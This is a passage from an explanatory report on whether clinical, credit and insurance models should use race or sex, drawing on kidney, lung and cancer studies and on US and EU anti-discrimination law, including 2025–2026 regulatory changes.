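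Some candidates may have lost out under the policy, because each kidney can go to only one person and moving some people up the list must move others down. Transplant rates were rising overall during these years, and candidates who were not Black might have gained more of that increase without the policy. About a third of Black candidates received credits, so any loss would be spread thinly over the much larger group of candidates who did not.

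Many Black candidates received no credit. CU Anschutz reports that, in a separate study by Schold, 32% of Black candidates' listings had a modification in the first year. Some people had no earlier test because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys had already failed. Others no longer had the records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* (2026) followed up 274 candidates whom one hospital considered eligible. Of these, 109 received credit, ranging from one month to 21 years with a median of 1.7 years, but 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The remedy relied on old medical records, which are likely to be worst for patients who had the least care.

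### Race in donor scores and hospital ratings

The transplant network also used race in its donor index, which ranks donated kidneys by how soon they are likely to fail, with higher values for worse kidneys. The index scored kidneys from Black donors as worse than otherwise similar ones until the network removed race from it in 2024. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring on Donor Kidney Utilization* (2026) reports how often surgeons used donated kidneys before and after the change. The table shows the figures for Black donors.

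| Donor index | Share of kidneys, before | Share of kidneys, after | Used, before | Used, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 (best) | 7% | 18% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 21–34 | 11% | 12% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| 35–85 | 46% | 50% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| 86–100 (worst) | 36% | 20% | 37.0% | 34.4% |
| All | | | 66.9% | 71.5% |

Use fell within every category but rose overall. The earlier drug example had the same kind of reversal, with a similar cause. Rescoring moved many kidneys out of the worst category. These were probably weaker than the kidneys already in the categories they joined but stronger than those that stayed in the worst category, so the average rate of use fell in both groups. The overall rate is the better guide to the policy. It rose by 4.6 percentage points for Black donors and 2.0 points for others, which suggests that removing race saved some usable kidneys, although other things may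 have changed over the same period.

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people and for most dialysis patients, also used race to compare dialysis centres. A centre with sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is good, so Medicare adjusts for differences between patients. In July 2025 officials stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity information used in this calculation. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations…* (2026) reports an analysis in which the change could make thousands of centres appear better or worse even if their care stayed the same.

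When a model compares survival between medical centres, race is a confounder if it is related both to how long patients live and, through where they live, to which centre they attend. Omitting race then attributes to the centres differences in survival that they did not cause. But if centres that mainly treat one racial group give worse care, a model that adjusts for race may attribute some of the extra deaths to race instead of to the centres.

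### Reference values for the lungs

In a lung function test, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a spirometer, which measures the volume of air. Doctors compare the result with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations also had separate versions for four ethnic groups. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) explains that this was because Black people's lung function is 12% to 15% lower than that of white people of the same age, sex and height.

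In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended one equation, GLI Global, for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that this equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones, and that "race-neutral" refers only to how doctors select the reference value. GLI Global therefore produces the attribute-averaged predictions described earlier.

Suppose the reference volume is 4.0 litres for a white worker and 3.5 litres for a Black worker of the same age, sex and height, and the averaged equation gives 3.75 for both. An employer requires at least 83% of the reference value, and a disability scheme pays people who fall below that threshold.

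| Worker | Measured volume | Race-specific reference | Averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.0 litres | 86% | 80% |
| White | 3.2 litres | 80% | 85% |

Under the race-specific equations, only the Black worker gets the job and only the white worker gets compensation, even though the white worker breathes out more air. The averaged equation reverses both decisions. The same change can therefore help a Black patient who claims compensation for damaged lungs and hurt one who applies to be a firefighter. By lowering a Black patient's result, it might also lead a surgeon to refuse an operation for lung cancer.

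Removing race from the equations has a large effect on diagnoses. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) applied race-specific and race-neutral equations to Black and white participants. With the race-neutral equations, more than 10% of the Black participants received a new finding of restriction, meaning that their lungs seemed to hold too little air, and the severity rose for more than 20%. The number of Black participants with restriction increased by nearly 40%. Findings of obstruction, or blocked airways, changed less. Doctors diagnose obstruction from the ratio of two volumes, and if adjusting for race lowers both reference values by a similar proportion, their ratio stays about the same.

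Whether the extra diagnoses are correct depends on why the volumes differ. If body build explains the difference, height is an imperfect measure of how large a person's lungs should be, and race-specific values crudely correct this measurement error. If polluted air in segregated neighbourhoods explains it, pollution is a mediator between race and lung function, and race-specific values treat its damage as normal for Black people. Residualising has the same fault when it removes a real difference along with a false one. Both explanations are probably partly right, since ancestry and environment each affect lung function.

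The volume of air is measured directly, but nobody observes whether it is "normal", so a better test of reference values is how well they predict what later happens to patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) summarises research in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality in different racial groups, and race-specific values predicted clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. If smaller volumes were harmless in Black people, the race-specific values should have predicted better. This is a good reason to give up the race-specific equations, though it doesn't show that every cut-off is right under the race-neutral one. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, accept that all reference equations have limitations and call on the field to re-evaluate decisions based on thresholds.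 The American Thoracic Society is still working to speed up the adoption of GLI Global.

### Predicting the return of a cancer

The lung equations compared patients with the average of their own racial group, a practice called norming, which made Black patients look healthier. A cancer risk model instead uses race to predict disease. If the disease is more common among Black patients, including race raises their predicted risk, and leaving it out can keep them from getting care.

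Khor and colleagues studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. They fitted models of the risk that the cancer would return within three years, using predictors such as age, tumour stage and treatment. One model omitted race and ethnicity, while another included them and allowed their effect to vary with tumour stage. They tested each model on patients it had not been trained on, and classed anybody with a predicted risk above 5% as needing close follow-up.

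| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
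| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

False alarms are patients the model flagged whose cancer did not return. Net benefit is the number of recurrences a model catches minus a penalty for unnecessary follow-up, expressed as a share of the highest possible value.

Including race also improved calibration for Black patients. Without it, the model predicted too little risk for those at high risk and too much for those at low risk. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may worsen predictions for minority patients and lead to inappropriate care.

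Using race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group, but it widened the gap in false-alarm rates between the best and worst groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. For Black patients, net benefit was slightly higher without race, and AUROC fell from 0.79 without race to 0.76 with it. This fall probably comes from the interaction between race and tumour stage. A race term alone adds the same amount to every Black patient's score, so their order does not change. An interaction can reorder them, and 554 Black patients are few for estimating one. Models with more interactions, or a separate model for each group, did no better overall.

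The numbers of patients involved are also small. A rough calculation from the recurrence rates suggests that the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among white patients, and about ten fewer among other patients, than the model without it. At this cut-off, including race mostly changed whose recurrences the model missed, and the overall share missed rose only from 7.2% to 7.3%.

Race was most likely a proxy for mediators missing from the data. The model already included tumour stage and chemotherapy, so the race term covers whatever else links race to recurrence, such as living conditions or the quality of later care. The outcome is less certain than in the kidney studies because the researchers identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment. If a patient did not return to hospital, a recurrence could go unrecorded. The researchers acknowledge that such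 errors could affect the results in an unknown direction. All the patients had the same insurer, which limits the problem but makes them unlike patients elsewhere.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. With race and ethnicity included, the model was well calibrated in every group. It flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced breast cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would. The paper favours including race because advanced cancer makes up a larger share of cases among Black and Hispanic women than among Asian women.

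### Family history that the records miss

Race may also matter because hospitals collect better information about some patients than others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, using data on 77,836 adults from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly at community health centres in 12 southeastern states. About 69% were Black and the rest were white.

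Having a relative with colorectal cancer is a known risk factor for the disease. In total, 5.9% of Black participants reported such a relative, compared with 8.4% of white participants, even though colorectal cancer was slightly more common among Black participants. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history (7.2% compared with 4.4%). A record of "no family history" is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white patient.

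The researchers fitted two models of the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer. The blind model, which left out race, estimated that a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. The second model included race and let the effect of family history vary with it, which gave estimates of 1.80 for white participants and 1.02, or almost no effect, for Black participants. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

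Adding race barely improved the ranking of patients by risk. AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 for all participants. Adding race had a much larger effect on who counted as high-risk. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk, and including race raised their share of the riskier half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

This is strong evidence that the blind model would have sent too few Black participants for screening, but weaker evidence that missing family histories were the cause. If people who report an affected relative are right, and 5% of those who report none have one, the apparent effect of family history falls only from 1.80 to about 1.73. If a quarter of those who report none have one, it is still 1.50. For the effect to fall close to 1, many reports of an affected relative would also have to be wrong, or family history would have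 to predict cancer less well in Black participants for some other reason. Zink and colleagues recognise that other kinds of misreporting and omitted variables may contribute. They repeated the analysis with different definitions of family history and with education, income and insurance in the model, and the difference remained.

The larger share of Black participants in the high-risk half must also come mostly from the 1.38, since only about one in 17 of them reported a family history. Race in this model therefore partly corrected for measurement error and partly stood in for unequal screening, access to care and environment.

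The outcome was a cancer diagnosis, taken from registries, death records and follow-up surveys. Some cancers may be missing, but few people would dispute the ones recorded. Other models predict doctors' decisions, such as whether to admit a patient to hospital. If doctors sent Black patients home more readily than equally ill white patients, a model that included race would learn that pattern. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions from emergency department* (2026) compared models with and without race, and warns that including it may lead to underestimates of some groups' chances of admission. The paper suggests that race may be more useful for checking such models than for making their predictions.

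### How much race improves a decision

Manski and colleagues argue that a doctor who wants the best expected result for a patient should use everything that helps predict illness, including race. Race is useful if it changes the probability of illness, even if it does not cause the illness and is not a well-defined category. They prove that ignoring it generally leaves patients of all races worse off, even when racism earlier in life created the difference in risk. In their view, society should tackle those causes through prevention, and a doctor does not help by ignoring race when treating the resulting illness.

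The proof concerns true probabilities. Adding a predictor can make a fitted model worse, as happened when Khor and colleagues added interaction terms, and a model trained on biased records can use race to reproduce the bias. The argument is still sound within its assumptions.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) examined how much patients gain when models use race to predict their risk of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They took established models that use race and treated their predictions as correct. They then averaged over race to calculate what a model without race would predict from the other risk factors.

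To value the decisions, they gave a correct treatment a benefit of 1 and subtracted c for the downsides of every treatment, correct or not. Treating a patient with risk r is worth r − c on average, so a doctor should treat when r is above c. The recommended cut-off therefore implies a value for c. If guidelines advise statins above a risk of 7.5%, then c is 0.075, and a patient whose risk is exactly 7.5% neither gains nor loses from treatment.

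Adding race to a risk model has limited benefit. Suppose the treatment threshold is 7.5%, and among patients with certain test results, half have a risk of 7% and half a risk of 9%, depending on race. A model without race gives them all 8% and recommends treatment. A model with race spares the patients at 7%, who each gain 0.075 − 0.07 = 0.005 units. The total gain is 25 units per 10,000 of these patients, or 0.5 units per 10,000 people if only 2% of the population have such results.

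| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT screening |
| Cut-off | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Patients with the same recommendation either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The race-blind predictions were badly calibrated, too low for Black people for heart disease and lung cancer and too high for Asian people for breast and lung cancer. Yet including race changed the recommendation for few people, and their risks were close to the cut-off. For heart disease, the average person whose recommendation changed gained about a hundredth of the benefit of a correct treatment. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 for any disease. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating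 the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, had found the same pattern for diabetes.

These estimates assume the cut-offs are right. If one group benefits more from early treatment than another, its cut-off should be lower, and Coots and colleagues accept that including race could then bring more benefit. Including race also brings more benefit when treatment is scarce. If statins were limited to the roughly one quarter of the population with a heart disease risk above 12%, using race would bring Black patients 80 units per 10,000 on top of 533. The people near this cut-off would all benefit from treatment, so each wrong decision does more harm.

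Transplants are scarce in this way, so the finding that race rarely matters does not carry over to the kidney list. Scarcity also changes the ethics. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes decisions where people's interests compete from those where they converge. A patient and a doctor considering a scan both want the most accurate risk estimate, and nobody else loses. On a waiting list, an estimate that raises one patient's priority lowers another's, and accuracy alone does not settle who should come first.

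Critics of using race in medicine object to more than its effect on individual decisions. They argue that race is a social category that does not closely match genes or living conditions, and that when the cause of a difference is unknown, medicine should choose the practice more likely to reduce inequality. Briggs, whom Manski and colleagues quote, accepts that the best decisions use every relevant predictor but argues that race differs from other predictors because it is a proxy for so many things and enters the data through biased institutions. Jones and Cerdeña go further, and The EDU Ledger reports that Jones thinks doctors' use of race sets a "pernicious precedent" by encouraging people to think that race is real.

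Showing that a model is accurate does not answer that last objection, because the harm would fall on society rather than on the patient whose risk the doctor is estimating. But the size of the gain from including race still matters. If including race changes one recommendation in 50 and hardly improves that one, even a modest social harm could outweigh the benefit. The harm would have to be considerable to outweigh the benefit when race determines whether a group at higher risk gets screened at all.

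Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that they consider the need for race temporary and that better measures of people's genes and environments could replace it. Cystatin C has already replaced race in one kidney equation, though fewer laboratories measure it than creatinine.

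## What anti-discrimination law lets a modeller do with the attribute

American law restricts the use of race and sex even when they help predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job, as Hellman explains in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025). A modeller therefore has to check separately whether the law permits collecting the attribute, training with it, scoring people with it and testing the finished model with it.

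### Different treatment and unequal results

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. European law distinguishes similarly between direct and indirect discrimination.

Using the lender's full model is disparate treatment, because it scores neighbours of different races 30 points apart. The blind model scores neighbours alike but gives group 1 scores about 23 points higher on average, so a claim against it would normally be for disparate impact.

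Under federal lending rules in force until 2026, a borrower making a disparate-impact claim first had to show that a practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could answer that the practice met a legitimate business need, but this defence failed if a less disparate practice could reasonably meet that need just as well.

A borrower might propose the averaged model as the alternative, since it narrows the gap to 12 points. The lender would reply that it fits the recorded defaults less well. The borrower's case would be stronger with evidence that most of the 0.3 is label bias, because the averaged model would then be more accurate. If the lender refuses the riskiest half of applicants, both models refuse the same people, so switching doesn't help the borrower.

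The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public bodies, while statutes govern private lenders and employers. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment since 1971 and in housing since 2015, but it has never decided whether plaintiffs can bring them in lending cases.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* against universities that gave applicants an advantage because of their race. The majority reasoned that because places are limited, an advantage for one race is a disadvantage for others. Universities may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, such as discrimination the applicant has overcome. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, highlights the Court's warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly",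 which makes proxies for race a problem for universities too. The case was about admissions, and the Court did not decide whether a modeller may train a model with race.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their regulations and stop bringing cases.

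The Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its Title VI regulations in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Title VI prohibits racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). These changes matter because the regulations became the main basis for disparate-impact enforcement after the Supreme Court held in 2001 that Title VI itself does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

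Housing is different, because the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving interpretation to the courts (HUD, 2026). This was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) described its likely effects in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. If HUD adopted it, tenants and borrowers could still sue, but courts would no longer have HUD's step-by-step test to guide them.

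The change in lending went further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July, rejects disparate-impact claims under the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB argues that the law's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes does not refer to results, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The earlier regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which the CFPB considers too weak a basis.

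Opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under another section of the Fair Housing Act, even though that section has no wording about results. The CFPB replied that the section includes an exemption for property appraisers, which would serve no purpose if the section did not allow disparate-impact claims. It found no such exemption in the lending law. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims in lending, but the CFPB objected that neither had analysed the statute's text.

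The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, in National Mortgage News, reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect. The CFPB accepts that courts have the final say on what the statute means, so its rule may not settle the question.

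Lenders still have reasons to check for disparate impact, since the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and some states have their own laws. NFHA (2026) reports that in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and health care.

In health care, a 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covered clinical algorithms. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other organisations with federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It did not ban such inputs outright, so a hospital could keep race in a cancer model if it took reasonable steps against discrimination.

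### What an American lender may do at each step

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex. The main exceptions are mortgages, where lenders must collect this information for monitoring, and self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance.

The regulation also bars credit scores from using protected attributes as variables. Age is the only exception, but the score may not count old age against an applicant.

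The law is less clear on training. The averaged model includes race as a variable when the lender estimates the weights but not when it scores an applicant, and the regulation does not distinguish between these stages. However, a lender that collects race for a self-test may use the information only for that test. Estimating the weights of a working credit model goes beyond checking compliance, so the lender is probably not allowed to train the averaged model on these data.

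Lenders that do not know their applicants' race can estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses. Several organisations asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The 2026 rule also narrows an exception that let lenders consider race to help a group. For-profit lenders could previously restrict a special credit programme to people of a particular race or sex if those people would probably not get credit on ordinary terms. These lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a programme.

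Since 1991, federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. If a hiring model counts as such a test, an employer cannot use the separate thresholds for each group that Rambachan and colleagues recommend for college admissions.

### Sex and ethnicity in European law

European insurers have more freedom to use sex while building a model, but they cannot charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. Directive 2004/113/EC prohibited this but let member states make exceptions where sex was a determining factor in the risk. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that option from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. An insurer therefore cannot charge women less than men for car insurance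 on the basis of sex, even if women have fewer accidents in its data.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers collect data on sex and use them in aggregate calculations, as long as individual men and women do not pay different prices as a result. Insurers may also use a feature that correlates with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if it affects risk in its own right.

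The attribute-averaged price seems to fit these guidelines well. Engine size affects the price only as much as it does among drivers of the same sex, and a man and a woman with the same features pay the same price.

Data on ethnicity are harder to collect because EU data protection law gives them special protection, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those for credit scoring, recruitment, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Developers may process these data only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

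These conditions suit averaging better than residualising, which requires knowing each new customer's group. The permission applies only to data protection law, so it does not allow a firm to charge people differently because of their ethnicity.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027. In drafting the Omnibus, the Commission also proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to firms that use a system they did not develop. A firm that would rely on either extension should check the final wording before collecting data.

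| Step | American lender, race | European insurer, sex |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Generally barred, except for mortgages and self-tests | Allowed |
| Training | Probably barred | Allowed if individual prices do not depend on sex |
| Scoring | Barred | Barred |
| Testing | Allowed in a self-test, but unclear for estimated race | Allowed |

### When a feature becomes an unlawful proxy

Both legal systems allow some features that correlate with a protected attribute, so they need a way to distinguish ordinary features from unlawful proxies. Hellman sorts the proposals for doing this into statistical, explanatory and intentional theories.

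In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) offer a statistical theory in which a neutral practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from that harm. They imagine a life insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook group promoting genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each customer's genetic risk, so it is a proxy for that risk. It need not be a proxy for race, even though the higher price mostly affects African Americans, because membership might predict claims equally well after the insurer accounts for race.

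Hellman objects that this theory misses redlining by a blind algorithm. Postcode predicts repayment partly because it correlates with wealth and income, so it would still be useful to a lender that accounted for race. Hellman reads the theory as requiring a proxy to owe all its predictive power to the protected attribute, and the objection works on that reading. But Prince and Schwarcz's definition includes the words "at least in part". Almost half of the district's weight in the blind model comes from race, so the blind lender's use of it counts as proxy discrimination.

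Under an explanatory theory, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination or injustice explains its link to the protected attribute. Postcodes in segregated cities count as proxies, but the Facebook group probably doesn't, since people with a genetic risk might seek each other out even in a perfectly just society. Hellman proposed and criticised a version of this theory in earlier work.

Under American constitutional law, discrimination depends on intention. A Massachusetts law gave veterans, 97.7% of whom were men, a lifelong preference for state jobs. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld it because the legislature had not adopted it in order to exclude women. The CFPB's 2026 rule similarly treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies only if the lender intends to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute.

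| Theory | Facebook group, for genetic risk | District in the blind model | District in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, partial dependence | Proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Statistical, complete dependence | Proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Explanatory | Probably not a proxy | Proxy if discrimination explains where people live | The same |
| Intentional | Proxy only if the insurer intends it | Proxy only if the lender intends it | The same |

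The intentional theory can also apply to attempts to help a disadvantaged group. Hellman gives the example of a university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college in order to admit more students from racial minorities. A July 2025 memorandum from the Attorney General to recipients of federal funds, which uses almost the same wording as the CFPB's rule, treats such criteria as unlawful. A lender that lowered the district's weight from 0.38 to 0.20 might face the same accusation. It could answer that it aimed to measure the district's effect correctly and would have made the same correction even if that had hurt group 1.

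Hellman argues that the right definition of a proxy depends on why the law protects the attribute, because calling a feature a proxy means that the law should treat it like the attribute. If the purpose is to prevent deliberate exclusion, intention is what matters. If the purpose is to keep past injustice from limiting people's opportunities, the explanatory theory fits better, and even the averaged model may give the district too much weight.

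Fagan instead compares models, and argues that if two are equally accurate, the law should prefer the one whose features are weaker proxies. Where accuracy differs slightly, lawmakers could limit how strong the proxies may be. Fagan would leave plaintiffs to find the better model, as long as they can get data for testing. Plaintiffs would also need to know people's race or sex to measure how strong the proxies are.

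### Whether training with the attribute is unequal treatment

Legal scholars disagree about methods that use race in training to correct a model, and Fagan summarises several of their positions. Kim argues that some of these methods are not discrimination and so need no special justification. Bent thinks they require the same justification as affirmative action. Ho and Xiang stress that such methods necessarily consider race, and Mayson warns that using race in a model may count as intentional discrimination.

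The lender's example supports Kim's view of the averaged model. Compared with the blind model, the averaged model lowers the score of everyone in the district by 9 points and raises everyone else's by 9. The four-fifths of group 1 who live in the district benefit, but so do the fifth of group 0 who live there, and the fifth of group 1 who live elsewhere lose. The change in a person's score depends on where they live, whatever their race, whereas a racial preference in admissions distinguishes between otherwise identical applicants.

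A critic could reply that the lender still used race to decide which neighbourhoods should benefit. *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, partly supports both sides. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, but added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Training a model before anyone has been scored looks more like designing a test, while replacing a working model because of its effect on different races is closer to what New Haven did.

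Other methods are harder to defend. The full model and residualising both use each person's race to calculate the score, which is different treatment. A network trained for demographic parity may not need anyone's race after training, but it can weight a feature only because it correlates with race. Under the CFPB's definition, a lender that did this to help one racial group would probably be using an unlawful proxy.

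### What a blind rule prevents

A lender that cannot collect race cannot tell from addresses and defaults alone how much of the district's weight comes from race. Suppose race made no difference to default, and living in the district raised the default rate from 0.16 to 0.54 in both groups. The lender would see the same records as in the original population, where the default rate is also 0.54 in the district and 0.16 elsewhere. The weight of 0.38 would be correct in the new population, but it is nearly twice the correct figure in the original one.

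Banning the district as well would leave this lender with nothing to base its decisions on. Prince and Schwarcz expect that in a model with many features, banning obvious proxies will lead the algorithm to use less obvious ones. They suggest requiring firms to collect the protected attribute, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of the other features, as averaging does. Neither remedy is possible under a law that prohibits using the attribute at any step.

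Such a rule does permit a third remedy, collecting better data on whatever links race to default. If family wealth accounts for the whole 0.3, a blind model that includes wealth can give the district its correct weight of 0.20. But the lender must know what to measure, and without data on race it cannot check whether the new feature has solved the problem.

The CFPB defends blindness to race by arguing that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to consider race when they design their policies, and even to balance outcomes between races. Critics replied that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this. The concern is still reasonable, because a lender has to consider race to search for a model with a smaller racial gap.

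A stronger argument is that a ban on using race in training is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on the lender's intentions. A lender with data on race could use them to correct the district's weight, or to pick, from many equally accurate models, the one that refuses the most members of group 1. Neither model would need race as an input, so a court would have to work out why the lender chose it. The ban makes deliberate abuse harder but leaves accidental proxy effects in place.

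How much a modeller loses under a blind rule depends on the features. In Yang and Dobbie's bail data, averaging changed the racial mix of released defendants only slightly compared with leaving race out, so a court that had to use the blind model would lose little. The lender in the example would lose more. A trusted third party could hold the data on race and estimate the weights, as in Zhang and colleagues' insurance scheme, which would give the lender less opportunity to misuse the data. It is unclear whether Regulation B would then let an American lender use those weights.
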